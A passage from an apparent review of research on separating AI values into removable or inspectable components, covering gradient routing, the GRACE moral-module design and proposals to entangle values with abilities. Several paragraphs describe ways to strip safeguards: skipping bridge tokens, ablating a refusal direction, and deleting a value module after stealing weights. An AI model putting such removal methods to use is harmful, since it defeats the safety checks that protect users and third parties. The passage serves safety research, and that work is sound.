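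This is the best evidence so far that developers can confine a value-related behaviour to a removable part. However, the researchers worked with one unwanted habit in a few kinds of task, and they only had to remove it. Installing a broad value such as honesty would be harder, because the examples that teach honesty also teach facts and language, and routing them all to one module would put that knowledge there too. Ward and colleagues already saw a version of this problem, since deleting neurons may also remove useful skills that the model happened to store in them.

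### Moral reasoning outside the language model

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose moving the value component out of the network altogether. Their design, GRACE, has three parts that act in turn:

permitted = MoralModule(observation)

proposal = DecisionModule(permitted, observation)

action = Guard(proposal, permitted, observation)

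The moral module applies explicit rules to decide which types of action are allowed. The decision module, which could be a language model, chooses the most useful action of an allowed type. The guard blocks the action if it doesn't fit any allowed type.

Each rule is a default that holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. In the paper's example, an AI therapy assistant starts with two rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient says they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The assistant keeps the patient's location private and does nothing. A human adviser then objects that the risk was foreseeable and the assistant should have reported it. The moral module adds a rule that foreseeable harm is a reason to report and ranks it above protecting data. Anyone can read and dispute the new rule, unlike a change spread across billions of weights.

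Suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about following wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. GRACE permits either action and leaves the choice to the language model, so the decision in the hardest case depends on the model's existing priorities. Applying the rules also requires recognizing that a message describes a foreseeable risk, which takes the kind of understanding that language models provide.

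GRACE should be the most portable of these designs, because its rules refer to situations and actions rather than any network's activations. It isn't yet clear how well it works. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but are still developing the full system. They plan to measure how much it reduces usefulness and speed, and how reliably it follows its rules.

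### Easy to inspect, easy to remove

Jahn and colleagues argue that combining goals and moral limits in one network creates a "flattening problem", in which nobody can see why the system made a decision, people affected by it have nothing specific to challenge, and safety tests have to cover the whole system at once. They say a separate component would let developers inspect and correct the values without changing the rest of the system.

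The same separation makes values easier to remove. Anyone who controls a model with SVGT can skip the bridge tokens, and attacks on Llama would again succeed 67% of the time instead of 18.5%. This matters most for models whose weights are public. When a company runs the model on its own servers, users can't remove the module, so the company gets the benefits of inspection with less risk. Ordinary safety training is not hard to remove either, since ablating a single direction stops many models from refusing, but finding that direction takes some work.

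If a separate module holds a model's good values, a thief who steals the model could remove that module with one line of code. Gradient routing largely avoids this weakness because developers detach the harmful part instead. A thief who steals the model after the deletion has to train the missing knowledge back in, which took 92 million tokens of biology text in the Wikipedia experiment.

Some people instead want to entangle values with abilities on purpose. If a model used the same machinery to understand other people's interests and to solve problems, removing its values would also damage its abilities. Under one proposal, developers would first train a model on tasks it can't complete without considering what others need. They would then protect the weights that matter most for this behaviour as the model learned new skills. They would also periodically retrain it on new moral situations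 it had generated, and train slightly altered copies to behave the same way, so that the values spread through the network.

Nobody has tested this combination, and its parts may work against each other. In experiments on ordinary tasks, protecting weights tended to make a network reuse the same representations for old and new tasks, while retraining on old examples tended to make it use separate ones. If the proposal is right, the representations of values and abilities will become more alike with each round of training. Even then, researchers would have to show that the model's decisions depended on the shared part.

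The existing entanglement in models gives some reason for doubt. Removing refusal from Llama-3.1-8B also damaged its moral judgement, but the model still complied with harmful requests. An attacker may not care about the damaged abilities. Entanglement can also link things that should be separate, as in the models whose ratings of grammar and price depended on whether a sentence described something immoral.

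If developers mistakenly trained a model toward a subtly wrong value and thoroughly entangled it with the model's abilities, removing that value would be as hard for them as removing a good one would be for an attacker.
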